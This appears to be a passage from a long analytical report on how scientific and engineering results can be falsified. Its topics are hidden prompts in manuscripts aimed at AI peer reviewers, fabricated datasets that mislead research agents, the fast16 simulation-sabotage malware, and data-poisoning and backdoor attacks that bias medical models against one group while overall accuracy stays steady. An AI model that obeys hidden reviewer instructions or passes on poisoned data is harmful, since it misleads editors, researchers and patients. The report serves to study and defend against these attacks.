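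The comparison with the unaltered document matters because many models approve nearly everything. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden prompts could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so the attack could add less than five percentage points for those models. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a small trial with GPT-4o and two rejected papers, in which a hidden request for praise had no clear effect because the reviews were already so positive.

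*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the same problem when it tested AI reviewers on rejected papers. Even without hidden text, the reviewers scored the papers above the borderline for acceptance. The high scores may not be model errors, since authors often improve a rejected paper before posting it online, and tend to post only the stronger ones.

Hidden instructions could also help the other attacks. Some agents in the study by Gyevnár and colleagues discarded the false dataset because it lacked peer review. If hidden text led an AI reviewer to recommend a fraudulent paper, and the editors followed the recommendation, the paper's data would have passed peer review, and such agents would no longer have that reason to discard it.

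### Human readers are fooled too

Fraud misled scientists long before research agents existed. In 1969 the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". Gyevnár and colleagues describe how companies later paid professional writers to draft papers for academics to sign. In 2014 publishers withdrew more than 120 computer-generated gibberish papers. The experts who believed GPT-2's threat reports worked in the field the reports covered.

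Gyevnár and colleagues did not give their false datasets to human researchers, so their results can't show that an agent is easier to fool than the person who would otherwise have chosen the data. A tired researcher might have done no better. Any argument that agents pose a new problem has to rest on how using them changes the circumstances surrounding the error.

Posting a false dataset takes one upload, so it is faster than a corporate campaign to place papers in journals, which needed writers, willing academics and months of review. But the attacker has less control than a company that chooses its authors and journals, and must wait for a stranger to ask an AI assistant a question that leads it to the dataset.

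Scale probably matters more. Suppose ten research groups ask their agents about the river, and five agents use the fabricated flood dates. A reviewer who treats the five reports as independent would divide the standard error of 0.11 by √5 and get 0.05. The false trend would look more than twice as precise, although all five reports use the same invented table. Groups have always reused the same data, but people who choose a dataset themselves usually know its name. When an agent chooses it, the name may appear only in a log or a reference that nobody checks.

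Using AI research assistants could increase or reduce scrutiny of data. An agent can check the origin of every dataset it downloads, which few people have the patience to do, but by default the tested agents almost never warned of a problem. Their users may also check less if a report already includes caveats and a confident account of its sources.

The experiment ended with the agents' reports, so it did not measure how many false findings would get past co-authors, reviewers and other researchers. That probably depends on how easily someone can repeat the measurement. A false flood trend would conflict with readings from the next gauge downstream, but a false finding about motivation might stand until someone ran a new study.

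## Who would tamper with results, and the fast16 precedent

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, to find out whether they would work. Anyone else would need a stronger motive, because stealing a file or shutting down a computer is usually easier than making a model return a wrong result that people believe.

### What a wrong result is worth

A wrong result can lead victims to put their own time and money into the wrong work. A thief who copies a design learns something, but the owner still has the design. If an attacker shuts down the owner's computers, the problem is obvious and the owner starts fixing it the same day. If the shutdown stops 20 engineers from working for a week, they lose about 0.4 person-years. Suppose instead that a falsified simulation makes a sound design look faulty. If the same engineers spend six months trying to repair it, not suspecting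 an intruder, they lose ten person-years.

The harm can continue after the victims find out. The Stuxnet malware sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing their operators normal readings. After its discovery, as Zetter describes in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Iranian engineers had reason to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. An organisation that finds one falsified result also has to work out which earlier results it can still trust.

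But the attacker has little control over what happens next. The victim might ignore the false number or happen to arrive at a better design because of it, and the attacker may never learn which. Falsified results are also useless to an extortionist who needs the victim to notice the damage and pay.

### Who might want one

The table sets out what five kinds of attacker could expect. It follows from their positions, not from a count of cases.

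| Attacker | Motive | Likely access | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Delay a weapons or industrial programme | Computer intrusion, a recruited insider, altered software | Low for the people involved, who are usually abroad |
| Competitor | Make a rival's product late or worse | Public data and models that the rival uses, or a bribed employee | Lawsuits and prosecution |
| Insider | Revenge, money, or hiding a mistake | Sensor data, training files, the model itself | High, because few people have the same access |
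| Contractor seeking approval | Get substandard work accepted | The design files and test data it submits | Lasts as long as the structure does |
| Fraudulent researcher | Publications, funding, reputation | Their own data and papers, public websites | Lasts as long as others can check the work |

A state that wants to delay a programme can use almost any error that keeps the engineers busy, whether it makes the results too high or too low. A contractor who wants one particular structure to look stronger than it is needs an error that does this and survives a review, so an attack that only makes the model unreliable would not help.

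The contractor and the researcher also have legitimate control of the input, so they can falsify it directly. A contractor who records a 5 m column as 4 m long doesn't need an adversarial attack, because even a perfect model will overstate the column's strength. An attack on a fragile model would mainly add deniability. If a change smaller than the usual measuring error is enough to raise the predicted strength, the record still matches the column on site, and the contractor can blame the software.

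Insiders and suppliers most resemble the attackers in the experiments, since the strongest attacks on damage monitors required either access to the model itself or control of its training. A competitor probably has the least incentive to tamper, because it would have to break the law to cause a delay it could not measure, and a single employee's testimony could expose it.

### The fast16 malware

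In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne published *fast16*, which describes malware that alters the results of engineering simulations. The malware's main parts have build dates from June to August 2005. When a computer loads a simulation program, fast16 changes parts of the program's code in memory. The program then runs as usual but produces false numbers.

Three weeks later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA, which simulates fast, violent events such as car crashes, metal forming and explosions, and AUTODYN, which does similar work. To find the right places in their code, fast16 uses 101 rules, each matching a short pattern of instructions. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the software.

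fast16 tampers with results only in full-scale simulations of detonations, when other features of the run suggest a nuclear weapon design. An engineer who tested an infected copy of LS-DYNA on a car crash would therefore have got the right answer. A backdoor in a learned model is similarly selective, although people who understood the simulation wrote fast16's conditions into ordinary code.

fast16 also copies itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a run on a second machine would have got the same false result. Its authors built it not to spread beyond that network, and it stays off computers that run any of 18 security products. Both restrictions would have reduced the chance of discovery.

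Symantec noticed that a rule group for an older build appears after one for a newer build. If the malware's developers added the groups in order, the engineers may have gone back to an older version when their results looked odd, and the developers may then have extended the malware to that version too. Zetter reports that Symantec's researchers also inferred that the attackers may have received continuing intelligence about which version the engineers were using. This inference also assumes that the groups were added in order.

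### What the engineers may have seen

The users' reaction is not publicly known. The most detailed account of the attackers' aim comes from Zetter, who interviewed Symantec's researchers and David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security. In this account, the false numbers made successful simulations look like failures, and the engineers kept changing a design that might already have worked. Albright thinks this would have wasted time and resources and lowered morale. He highly doubts that the faulty calculations reached real devices.

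In its written analysis, Symantec is less definite about the direction of the error. It says the tampering could have produced false failures, false successes or plain anomalies, and argues that any of these would probably have delayed the programme. In Symantec's test, the tampered software overstated how far the material had been compressed, which a design team would presumably have welcomed. This result is hard to reconcile with an attack meant only to make good designs look bad.

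The sources also differ on how noticeable the tampering was. Albright told Zetter that the engineers would probably not have found the results unusual if the values were only 1% to 5% too low. Symantec notes that fast16 changes single outputs without correcting everything that depends on them, so an expert might have seen inconsistencies. It raises the possibility that the attackers simply wanted to impair the software, sometimes noticeably. The apparent return to an older build fits this reading, because it suggests the engineers saw a problem and blamed the software. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that people in 2005 still considered computers mostly trustworthy, so they were unlikely to suspect sabotage first.

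An LS-DYNA simulation in a video that Israel's prime minister presented in 2018 as evidence of Iranian weapons work may show fast16's effects. Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* argues that the simulated design performs implausibly well, in a way that matches fast16's settings. Its author, security researcher Ruben Santamarta, does not consider himself qualified to rule out an ordinary physical explanation. If he is right, the malware made at least one result look too good, and that result later misled people outside the team that produced it.

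### What became of PKPM

Early reports raised the possibility that fast16 targeted software used to design buildings. SentinelOne searched a large collection of software for the patterns in fast16's rules, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The strongest matches suggested three possible targets: LS-DYNA, the Portuguese water-modelling program MOHID, and PKPM, a suite that Chinese engineers use to design buildings and analyse how they withstand wind and earthquakes.

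SentinelOne wrote that it could not yet identify the target definitively, but some coverage was less cautious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, for example, reported that SentinelOne had claimed fast16 was designed to target all three candidates. In May, The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) listed the three candidates alongside Symantec's two confirmed targets, and only LS-DYNA is in both groups.

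SentinelOne has since judged PKPM and MOHID unsuitable as targets, for reasons given in a July 2026 article that Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) republishes. The matching rules produce a meaningful series of changes in LS-DYNA but only haphazard fragments in PKPM and MOHID, often because a rule matches generic code that the compiler inserted. A compiler translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, and unrelated programs built with the same compiler can contain identical code.

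The file dates also suggest that PKPM was not the target. SentinelOne's original post lists ten PKPM files, nine of which have a build date. The earliest dates from December 2005, several months after the surviving copy of fast16, and the other eight from 2009 or later. Earlier versions of PKPM may have contained the same code, so the dates alone aren't conclusive. Together with the fragmentary matches, though, they leave little reason to think that fast16 was meant to falsify building designs.

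The list of targets may be incomplete. Symantec found three tampering mechanisms, and according to Reversemode, the software that one of them targets remains unknown. AUTODYN is a less certain target than LS-DYNA. SentinelOne's July article treats it as a claim by Symantec that has yet to be tested, because the researchers initially lacked the right version of the program.

### Authors and victims

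The evidence about who made fast16 is circumstantial. Its name appears in files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. One file lists software that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could avoid interfering with other countries' operations. The entry for fast16 includes the words "nothing to see here". This suggests that the NSA knew of the malware and regarded it as friendly, and makes it more likely that somebody used it. It doesn't show whether the United States or an ally wrote it.

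Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls the malware "probably US in origin" and states as fact that it was used against Iran. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain that Iran was the target, but then quotes Albright, who says that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but that he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, carried in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran a "credible target".

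The history of Iran's programme leaves some doubt too. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, but Israeli and German agencies thought it had resumed in 2005. Albright believes research continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations and no physical tests. If so, the engineers had little besides the simulations to rely on, so a false result would have been unusually hard to catch.

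### From program code to learned models

Fast16 attacked program code, not a learned model, so it is not evidence of how easily a surrogate model can be fooled or how well the attacks on weather models would work outside a laboratory.

The fast16 case is strong evidence of motive. Somebody considered false engineering results valuable enough to build tools for up to ten software versions, probably over several years. It is now much harder to argue that states would not choose such an indirect form of sabotage, at least when the target is as important as a nuclear weapons programme. The case does not show how often a contractor or a competitor would do the same for money.

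Attacking a learned model takes different skills from those needed to create fast16. Fast16's developers had to know which calculations mattered and which runs to leave alone, and Symantec considers that knowledge of the simulated process unusual in any era. An attacker with a learned model's parameters can use its gradients to find a damaging change with less understanding of the physics. However, the largest error isn't necessarily the most useful one. To keep a design team busy for months, the attacker still has to know which wrong answers the team would believe and how it would respond to them.

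An attacker with fast16's level of access could overwrite a surrogate's output, so making the surrogate more robust to altered inputs would not prevent the attack.

In 2005, by Thakur's account, engineers trusted their computers too much to suspect sabotage. Engineers today know that learned models sometimes make mistakes, so they may just retrain a surrogate that gives a strange answer. An attacker could benefit from this habit as much as from the earlier trust.

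### Attacks outside the laboratory

People have attacked AI models used in science in at least one way, by hiding instructions for AI reviewers in real manuscripts. A hidden instruction proves that someone made an attempt, but not that a model read the text or that an editor acted on the resulting review. This kind of cheating is also easy to trace, because the evidence is in a file with the authors' names on it. Those who tried it may have thought that nobody would look, or that the penalty would be mild.

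Other real incidents, such as the evasion of a commercial detector of fake web pages and the 2014 intrusion at NOAA, are similar but did not involve a known attack on a scientific AI model. The suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle Airport was apparently meant to win bets on the readings. None of the five attackers in the table has that motive, and it could apply to any model whose output affects who makes or loses money.

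The attacks on surrogates, AI weather models, protein models and damage monitors were experiments, so they don't show whether anyone has attacked such a model in daily use. Gyevnár and colleagues, who fed fabricated datasets to research agents, say that nobody has yet observed that attack outside their tests.

In either case, a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happened. More than 20 years passed between fast16's build date and the first public analysis. According to Zetter, someone uploaded a copy in October 2017 to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. In 2026 only one of those programs flagged the main file as malicious, and with limited confidence. Tampering that altered only a few sensor readings might be even harder to detect, because investigators might have no file to find and no way to tell the altered readings from those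 of a faulty instrument.

AI models may shorten such delays. SentinelOne's July article reports that several leading models, working alone, had mistaken fast16 for an ordinary rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. Two of them, used as assistants, helped cut three weeks of expert analysis to between eight and ten hours. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol later completed the whole investigation in all three test runs, though it worked under human supervision and made serious errors. In one run it first took the matches in PKPM and MOHID as a sign that fast16 was a harmless compatibility tool, then withdrew the idea.

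SentinelOne suspects that other important sabotage tools remain unrecognised in old malware collections, and looking for them is more practical now that analysis is easier. The same assistance with analysis could help an attacker understand a victim's simulation software, which very few people could once do. Symantec does not know whether a modern version of fast16 exists.

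## How wrong results lead to biased decisions

Most decisions depend on more than one result. A highways department reads reports on hundreds of bridges before it divides up a repair budget, and a hospital judges a diagnostic model by its record over thousands of scans. Ordinary errors partly cancel out over so many results, but an attacker can choose errors that are all in the same direction or that all affect the same people, and both patterns are usually called "bias".

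### Two meanings of bias

A result is biased in the statistical sense if its errors tend in one direction. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this with random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average. A result is biased in the social sense if its errors fall on one group. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines bias as a difference in performance for or against a subpopulation, as when a model diagnoses Black patients less accurately than white patients.

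Averaging removes only the random part of an error. Suppose sensors measure how far a bridge deck sags, each with a random error of about 10 mm, and an attacker lowers every reading by 3 mm. If the random errors are independent, the typical error in the average of n readings is

√(3² + 10²/n)

| Readings averaged | Random part (mm) | Directed part (mm) | Typical error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 10.4 |
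| 100 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.0 |

With 10,000 readings, the 95% confidence interval is only 0.2 mm wide on each side, and it surrounds the wrong value.

This mistake has happened unintentionally in vaccination surveys. From May to September 2021, two surveys overstated how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. The larger one, with a median sample of 25,000, was off by 37% on average. The smaller one, with 2,700 people and a more careful design, was off by 14%. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes the same problem in the United States.

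*Missing data as data* gives a formula for how many randomly chosen answers such a dataset is worth:

n ≈ [f / (1 − f)] × 1/r²

Here f is the share of the population in the dataset, and r is the correlation between being in the dataset and the answer a person gives. If a survey reaches 1% of the population and r is 0.01, it is about as accurate as a random sample of 101 people, whether it reaches 10,000 people in a city of one million or one million people in a country of 100 million. An attacker who selectively adds or deletes records creates this kind of correlation on purpose.

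### Two districts

Suppose two districts each have 100 bridges, 20 of which are damaged. A monitor finds 90% of the damaged bridges in both districts. An attack then cuts this to 50% in district B, and the department divides enough money for 14 repairs between the districts based on the damage recorded in each.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged bridges | 20 | 20 |
| On record before the attack | 18 | 18 |
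| On record during the attack | 18 | 10 |
| Repairs | 9 | 5 |
| Damaged bridges left | 11 | 15 |

The records are now biased in both senses. They show 28 damaged bridges instead of 40, and most of the missing ones are in B. Either kind of bias can also occur without the other. If the attack had cut detection to 50% in both districts, the records would miss half of all damage, but the money would still be split fairly. If the attacker instead added eight false alarms in A to the original attack, the total would return to 36, the same as before the attack, while the gap between the districts grew. Overall accuracy is also a poor warning sign, because it falls only from 98% to 94% without those false alarms.

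Suppose the department now trains a new model on these records, treating every bridge that passed the monitor's check as undamaged. Among bridges whose readings indicate a 50% chance of damage, the records will list 45% as damaged in A, where the monitor found 90% of the damaged bridges, but only 25% in B, where it found half. This assumes that, within each of A and B, the monitor misses damage equally often at all readings. The new model learns these rates. If the department inspects every bridge that scores above 40%, it will inspect a bridge in A and skip one in B with identical readings, even after the attack has ended.

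This depends on how the department makes its training labels. If it trained only on bridges that an inspector had visited regardless of the monitor's output, the false "sound" labels would not enter the training data.

### Models that miss disease in one group

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tried an attack of this kind on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 26,684 images and altered only the labels. For one group of patients at a time, they relabelled a share of the pneumonia cases as "no finding" and trained a network on the altered data. They did this for 17 groups (two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations) and seven shares, from 0 to 100%. The test images kept their correct labels.

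The main measure was the miss rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model classifies as healthy. When the team relabelled 75% of the women's cases, the miss rate for women rose significantly, and they report no significant effect on overall performance. But the overall miss rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, and women supplied 41% of the test images, so a large rise in the rate for women would also raise the overall rate. The attack is harder to detect when it targets a small group, such as patients aged up to 20, who supplied only 6% of the training images.

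The AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, also did not change significantly, even for women alone. It is the chance that the model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. If an attack lowers every woman's score by the same amount, the order of their scores stays the same, but more women with pneumonia fall below the cutoff for a diagnosis.

Comparing miss rates between groups can also mislead. When half of the youngest patients' pneumonia labels were flipped, the model's miss rate for them was still about 4 percentage points below the overall rate, and when three-quarters were flipped, it was about 5 points above. At some fraction in between, the two rates would be equal, and an audit comparing them would find no gap even though the model had become worse for these patients.

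Kulkarni and colleagues also score each group's vulnerability by how its errors change relative to the model's overall errors as more labels are flipped. Women scored 3.91 and men 3.59, but two other network designs reversed that order. The age finding is firmer because all three designs made patients up to 20 the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least. When women were the target, men scored −3.91, and Kulkarni and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the attack spared them. But with only two groups, one must do better than average if the other does worse, so the men's score would be negative even if their miss rate had risen a little.

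The paper calls the attack undetectable, which is fair if a developer checks the model against labels from the same source, because the researchers poisoned the validation data too. Checking the results for each group separately against clean labels would expose the larger attacks.

### Why the harm stays in one group

For the harm to stay in one group, the model has to be able to tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express this as

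p(disease | image) = Σ p(disease | image, group) × p(group | image)

If the image reveals the group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including a false rule for the group with false labels. Otherwise, it learns one rule from the true and false labels together and applies it to everyone. In the bridge example, a model that could not tell the districts apart would average 45% and 25% and give both bridges 35%. The department would then skip both, which is fairer but leaves more damage unrepaired.

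Jones and Glocker tested this on 11 combinations of image collection and patient group, mislabelling 25% of one group's positive cases. A network could hardly tell a patient's sex from photographs of the retina (an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing), but could tell it almost perfectly from chest X-rays (up to 0.99). They found no significant loss of accuracy where the AUROC was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the loss grew and mostly affected the mislabelled group. Chest X-rays, which Kulkarni and colleagues used, are therefore an especially good target.

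One defence is to remove information about the group from the data. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence on lung scans that another model had compressed into 1,408 numbers each. A simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from those numbers 99.4% of the time. When the team flipped the cancer labels of one sex, the gap between the sexes in the share of cancers found rose close to 1, the largest possible. The team then trained a second network to remove information about age and sex, which cut the accuracy of guessing sex to 64.7%. After that, the same attack never produced a gap above 0.046.

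That is a large improvement in fairness, but the gap would also be small if the model missed most cancers in both sexes. The formula above suggests that some of the harm would spread across both sexes.

An attack must be designed to create a gap between groups if the attacker wants one. *BadFair* (2024) reports that with an ordinary backdoor in a text classifier, accuracy differed by less than 0.2% between groups. Attacks designed to create a gap also work outside medicine. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that when several parties train one model together, malicious participants can increase its bias by up to 90% while its overall accuracy stays steady. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that an earlier method designed to keep such models fair failed to contain this attack. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes how an attacker who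 cannot compute gradients can poison training data to make a model biased.

### Where an error goes next

The two-district error spread because somebody reused the result. Other errors can spread in the same way through training data, rankings, citations and thresholds. The documented cases are laboratory experiments or honest mistakes, not attacks by real adversaries.

A model's output often becomes training labels for the next model, so an attack on labels, like the one in the laboratory pneumonia experiment, can carry bias into later models. A backdoor in a downloaded model can also survive further training. In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) describe a laboratory attack using a backdoor that makes a model fail mainly for one sex. After two more rounds of training, the model's accuracy on skin images with the trigger was still 28 to 33 percentage points lower for women than for men.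 On ordinary skin images, its accuracy was about 95%. The backdoor weakened with the extra training, as accuracy for women with the trigger recovered from 11% to between 61% and 65%.

A ranking affects which cases people examine, and therefore which errors they can find. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes an unintentional error of this kind. US health systems used a program that ranked patients for extra care by predicted cost, as a stand-in for illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program ranked Black patients too low. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An attacker could cause a similar effect by falsifying the records used to produce the ranking.

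*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that average growth was slightly negative in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians cited it to argue for spending cuts. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. After correcting this and changing some disputed choices about data and weighting, they put average growth at 2.2%. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error but maintained that high debt goes with slower growth. This was an honest mistake, but a finding based on a fabricated dataset could spread in the same way.

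A wrong cutoff affects every case later judged by it. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) simulated an unintentional labelling error in mammograms, using a model that decides whether breast tissue is dense. They grouped the images by three makes of scanner. For one make at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories as not dense. They then set the cutoff so that the model would raise false alarms on 10% of the non-dense images.

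When the model correctly flags a mislabelled dense image, it appears to have raised a false alarm, so keeping the apparent false-alarm rate at 10% requires a stricter cutoff. For the make that supplied 89% of the images, the model found 89.8% of the dense cases with a cutoff based on correct labels, but only 51.8% with one based on wrong labels. The real false-alarm rate for that make with the stricter cutoff was 1.2%. In the smallest group, with 2.7% of the images, wrong training labels lowered detection from 92.3% to 75.0% even when the cutoff was based on correct labels.

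### What can stop the spread

Appeals work better against false alarms than against missed problems. People whom a model wrongly accuses or rejects know about it and have a reason to object. A patient whose pneumonia was missed goes home believing the scan was clear, and may be sicker at the next visit, perhaps to another hospital. Residents of district B could complain about a rusting bridge, but the department would consult the same false records. A successful appeal also corrects only one case unless somebody counts the appeals by group.

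Even then, a gap between groups would not show that an attack had occurred. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found a difference of about 20% in the underdiagnosis rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, without any attack. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attack that made a model miss pneumonia in one group would take 6 to 12 months to discover, partly because the errors would resemble familiar disparities. They present this as a projection, not something observed in a hospital.

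Repeating a calculation, as Herndon and colleagues did, can't expose false records, so replication usually needs new data. Those data must include enough of the people affected. The poisoned pneumonia models kept their bias against women on two outside collections of X-rays, so a hospital that tested the models on those X-rays and separated the results by sex could have noticed the bias. The effect of the attack on patients up to age 20 did not show up, because these patients made up less than 1% of either collection.

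Follow-up measurements are the strongest check of the three, provided that they include cases the model has cleared. India's vaccination register exposed the surveys' error because it counted doses and did not depend on who chose to answer. In the bridge example, 2 of the 82 bridges recorded as sound in A are damaged (2.4%), compared with 10 of 90 in B (11%). If inspectors visited 30 randomly chosen "sound" bridges in B, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one damaged bridge, and would find three or four on average. A department that inspects only the bridges at the top of its list would never make those visits.

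## How a wrong result could get an unsafe structure approved

An approval can depend on a single number. When the recorded length of the steel column in the earlier example is changed to 4.04 m, the fragile surrogate predicts a buckling load of 1,900 kN, while the correct value is about 1,270 kN. Suppose the column has to carry 800 kN and the rules require a safety factor of 2.0 (an illustrative figure), meaning its strength must be at least twice the load. With the original record, the surrogate predicted 1,310 kN, a factor of 1.64, and an engineer would have rejected the column. With the changed record, the factor is 1,900/800 = 2.38, and the column passes. Because its true factor is about 1.6, the column still stands under its normal load and nobody sees anything wrong.

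For this to end in a collapse, five things have to be true:

1. The approval rests on the model's output.
2. The attack moves that output across the pass mark.
3. The safety factor does not absorb the error.
4. Independent checks miss it.
5. The structure meets a load it cannot carry.

Nobody has measured how likely each safeguard is to fail. If five safeguards each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, an attack would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. But the failures are probably not independent, because one error can defeat several safeguards at once.

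### What the engineer signs

Nobody is supposed to approve a column just because a surrogate passed it. In each of these fields, a person or an authority takes responsibility, and the rules say something about how to support the numbers:

| Field | Who takes responsibility | What they must check |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings (US) | A licensed engineer signs and seals the design, and a building official issues the permit | The official reviews the drawings and calculations but does not routinely recompute everything |
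| Large aircraft (US) | The manufacturer shows compliance, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design | Analysis can replace a strength test only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure |
| Nuclear plants (US) | The applicant submits a safety case, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues the licence | Someone other than the original designer verifies safety-related designs by review, alternative calculation or test |

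The AI tools that permit offices began using in 2025 mostly work at an earlier step. After the January 2025 fires, Los Angeles adopted software from Archistar that compares an applicant's plans with zoning and building rules. Such a tool can spot a missing drawing or a house too close to the boundary, which is a different task from calculating whether a column will buckle. Officials still decide whether to grant the permit.

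In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that drafts engineering and safety reports for nuclear licensing, which people then check. A surrogate like those trained on the heat exchanger could speed up the safety analysis itself, but the verification rule would still apply. That rule may change, because an executive order of May 2025 required the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. In November 2025, the European Union's aviation safety agency proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI, mainly for learned models that run inside aviation systems.

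Design offices can use learned models more freely, because the designs they propose still have to be approved. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for car design. A learned model, called a surrogate, estimates pedestrian injuries in milliseconds, while a full simulation takes hours, so a search can try thousands of designs. Engineers then run the full simulation on the selected ones.

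Approval could plausibly depend on a surrogate model if the model is used to choose which cases get a proper calculation, though its output does not seem to be the only evidence. Suppose a tower has 400 load cases, each a different combination of wind, snow and use. A surrogate ranks them, and the engineer runs the solver on the worst ten. If an attack moves the case that would break the tower to eleventh place, the engineer never runs the solver on it and approves an unsafe tower based on ten correct calculations.

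How often firms rely on learned models in this way is hard to establish, since they seldom publish the calculations behind an approval.

### Designs near the pass mark

The attacks on surrogates described earlier had no pass mark, and an error in either direction counted as a success. A weak column is approved only if the surrogate overstates its strength by enough to reach the pass mark. For the 4.04 m column, that means an overstatement of at least 26%, and for a column with a true factor of 1.2 it would be 67%.

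But designs tend to end up close to the pass mark, because extra strength adds cost and weight. Engineers often use an optimiser, a program that tries many candidates and keeps, say, the lightest one that passes. When a surrogate scores the candidates, the optimiser can pick a design that passes only because the surrogate is wrong, even without an attacker.

Suppose the surrogate's errors are random, average zero and have a typical size of 5%. Among the candidates are 1,000 columns that are slightly too light, with a true factor of 1.8. One of these will pass at 2.0 only if the surrogate overrates it by about 11%, which it will do for roughly 13 of them. The optimiser will rank those 13 above a sound column with a true factor of 2.0, because they are lighter. Someone who tested the surrogate on randomly chosen columns would have found it fairly accurate.

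Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, put a limit on this effect. If the errors average zero and have a typical size of σ, choosing the best-looking of N candidates overstates its value on average by at most

2σ√(ln N)

With σ = 5% and N = 1,000, the limit is 26%. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overstatement is about 16%. Ma and Zhao also prove that a surrogate can have a nearly perfect R², a standard measure of fit with a maximum of 1, and still pick the worst candidate. Their experiments involved choosing settings and designs for machine-learning models, so they support the mathematics but don't show how large the effect is for structures.

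Yeh (2026) measured this directly in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, using a power module, an electronic component for electric vehicles. The module's copper and ceramic layers expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the module and crack the ceramic. Yeh computed the warping and stress by finite-element analysis, which divides an object into small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. Each run took about 2.9 hours. Yeh simulated 60 designs, trained surrogates on 48 of them, and let optimisers vary the ceramic material and the thickness of three layers. Yeh then used finite-element runs to check 13 of the designs that the optimisers had chosen.

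The predictions of warping were within 1.1% of the finite-element results, but the predictions of ceramic stress were less accurate. The table shows the results for two of the optimisers, with the predicted stresses calculated from the reported errors. The last column gives the errors for the new designs that the optimisers chose after Yeh added the 13 checked designs to the training data.

| Chosen design | Predicted stress (MPa) | Finite-element stress (MPa) | Error | Error after retraining |
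|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best balance, first optimiser | 14.6 | 17.5 | −16.5% | −1.2% |
| Best balance, second optimiser | 14.9 | 17.3 | −13.4% | +2.5% |
| Lowest stress, first optimiser | 9.6 | 13.0 | −26.3% | −10.3% |
| Lowest stress, second optimiser | 9.6 | 12.9 | −26.0% | −10.4% |

Both of the "lowest stress" designs were worse than one that Yeh already had. A prediction of 9.6 MPa had looked like an improvement because the lowest stress among the original 60 designs was 10.55 MPa. The optimisers' searches had led to the edges of the permitted range, where the surrogate had little training data. Most of the designs on their shortlists had at least one layer within 1% of its thickest or thinnest permitted value.

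Three details weaken the result. The stress surrogate had already done badly on the 12 designs kept out of training, with an R² of about 0.3, so a careful user would have been warned, although cross-validation on the training designs gave a more reassuring 0.81. The finite-element stress is also uncertain. It changed by between −16% and +15% when Yeh reran four designs with smaller elements, so the 10% error that remained after retraining may not come from the surrogate. Yeh calls the stress results indicative. Finally, the experiment had no pass mark, so it shows that the optimisers found overrated designs but not that an unsafe one would have been approved.

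Sometimes the optimiser produces a design that is obviously wrong. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimised a glider's wing for a short landing. When they ran the optimiser without the surrogate's confidence score, the surrogate predicted a 17% lower value for the cost function, but the resulting wing's upper surface crossed its lower one. The reference solver failed at 92% of the operating points near the flight path.

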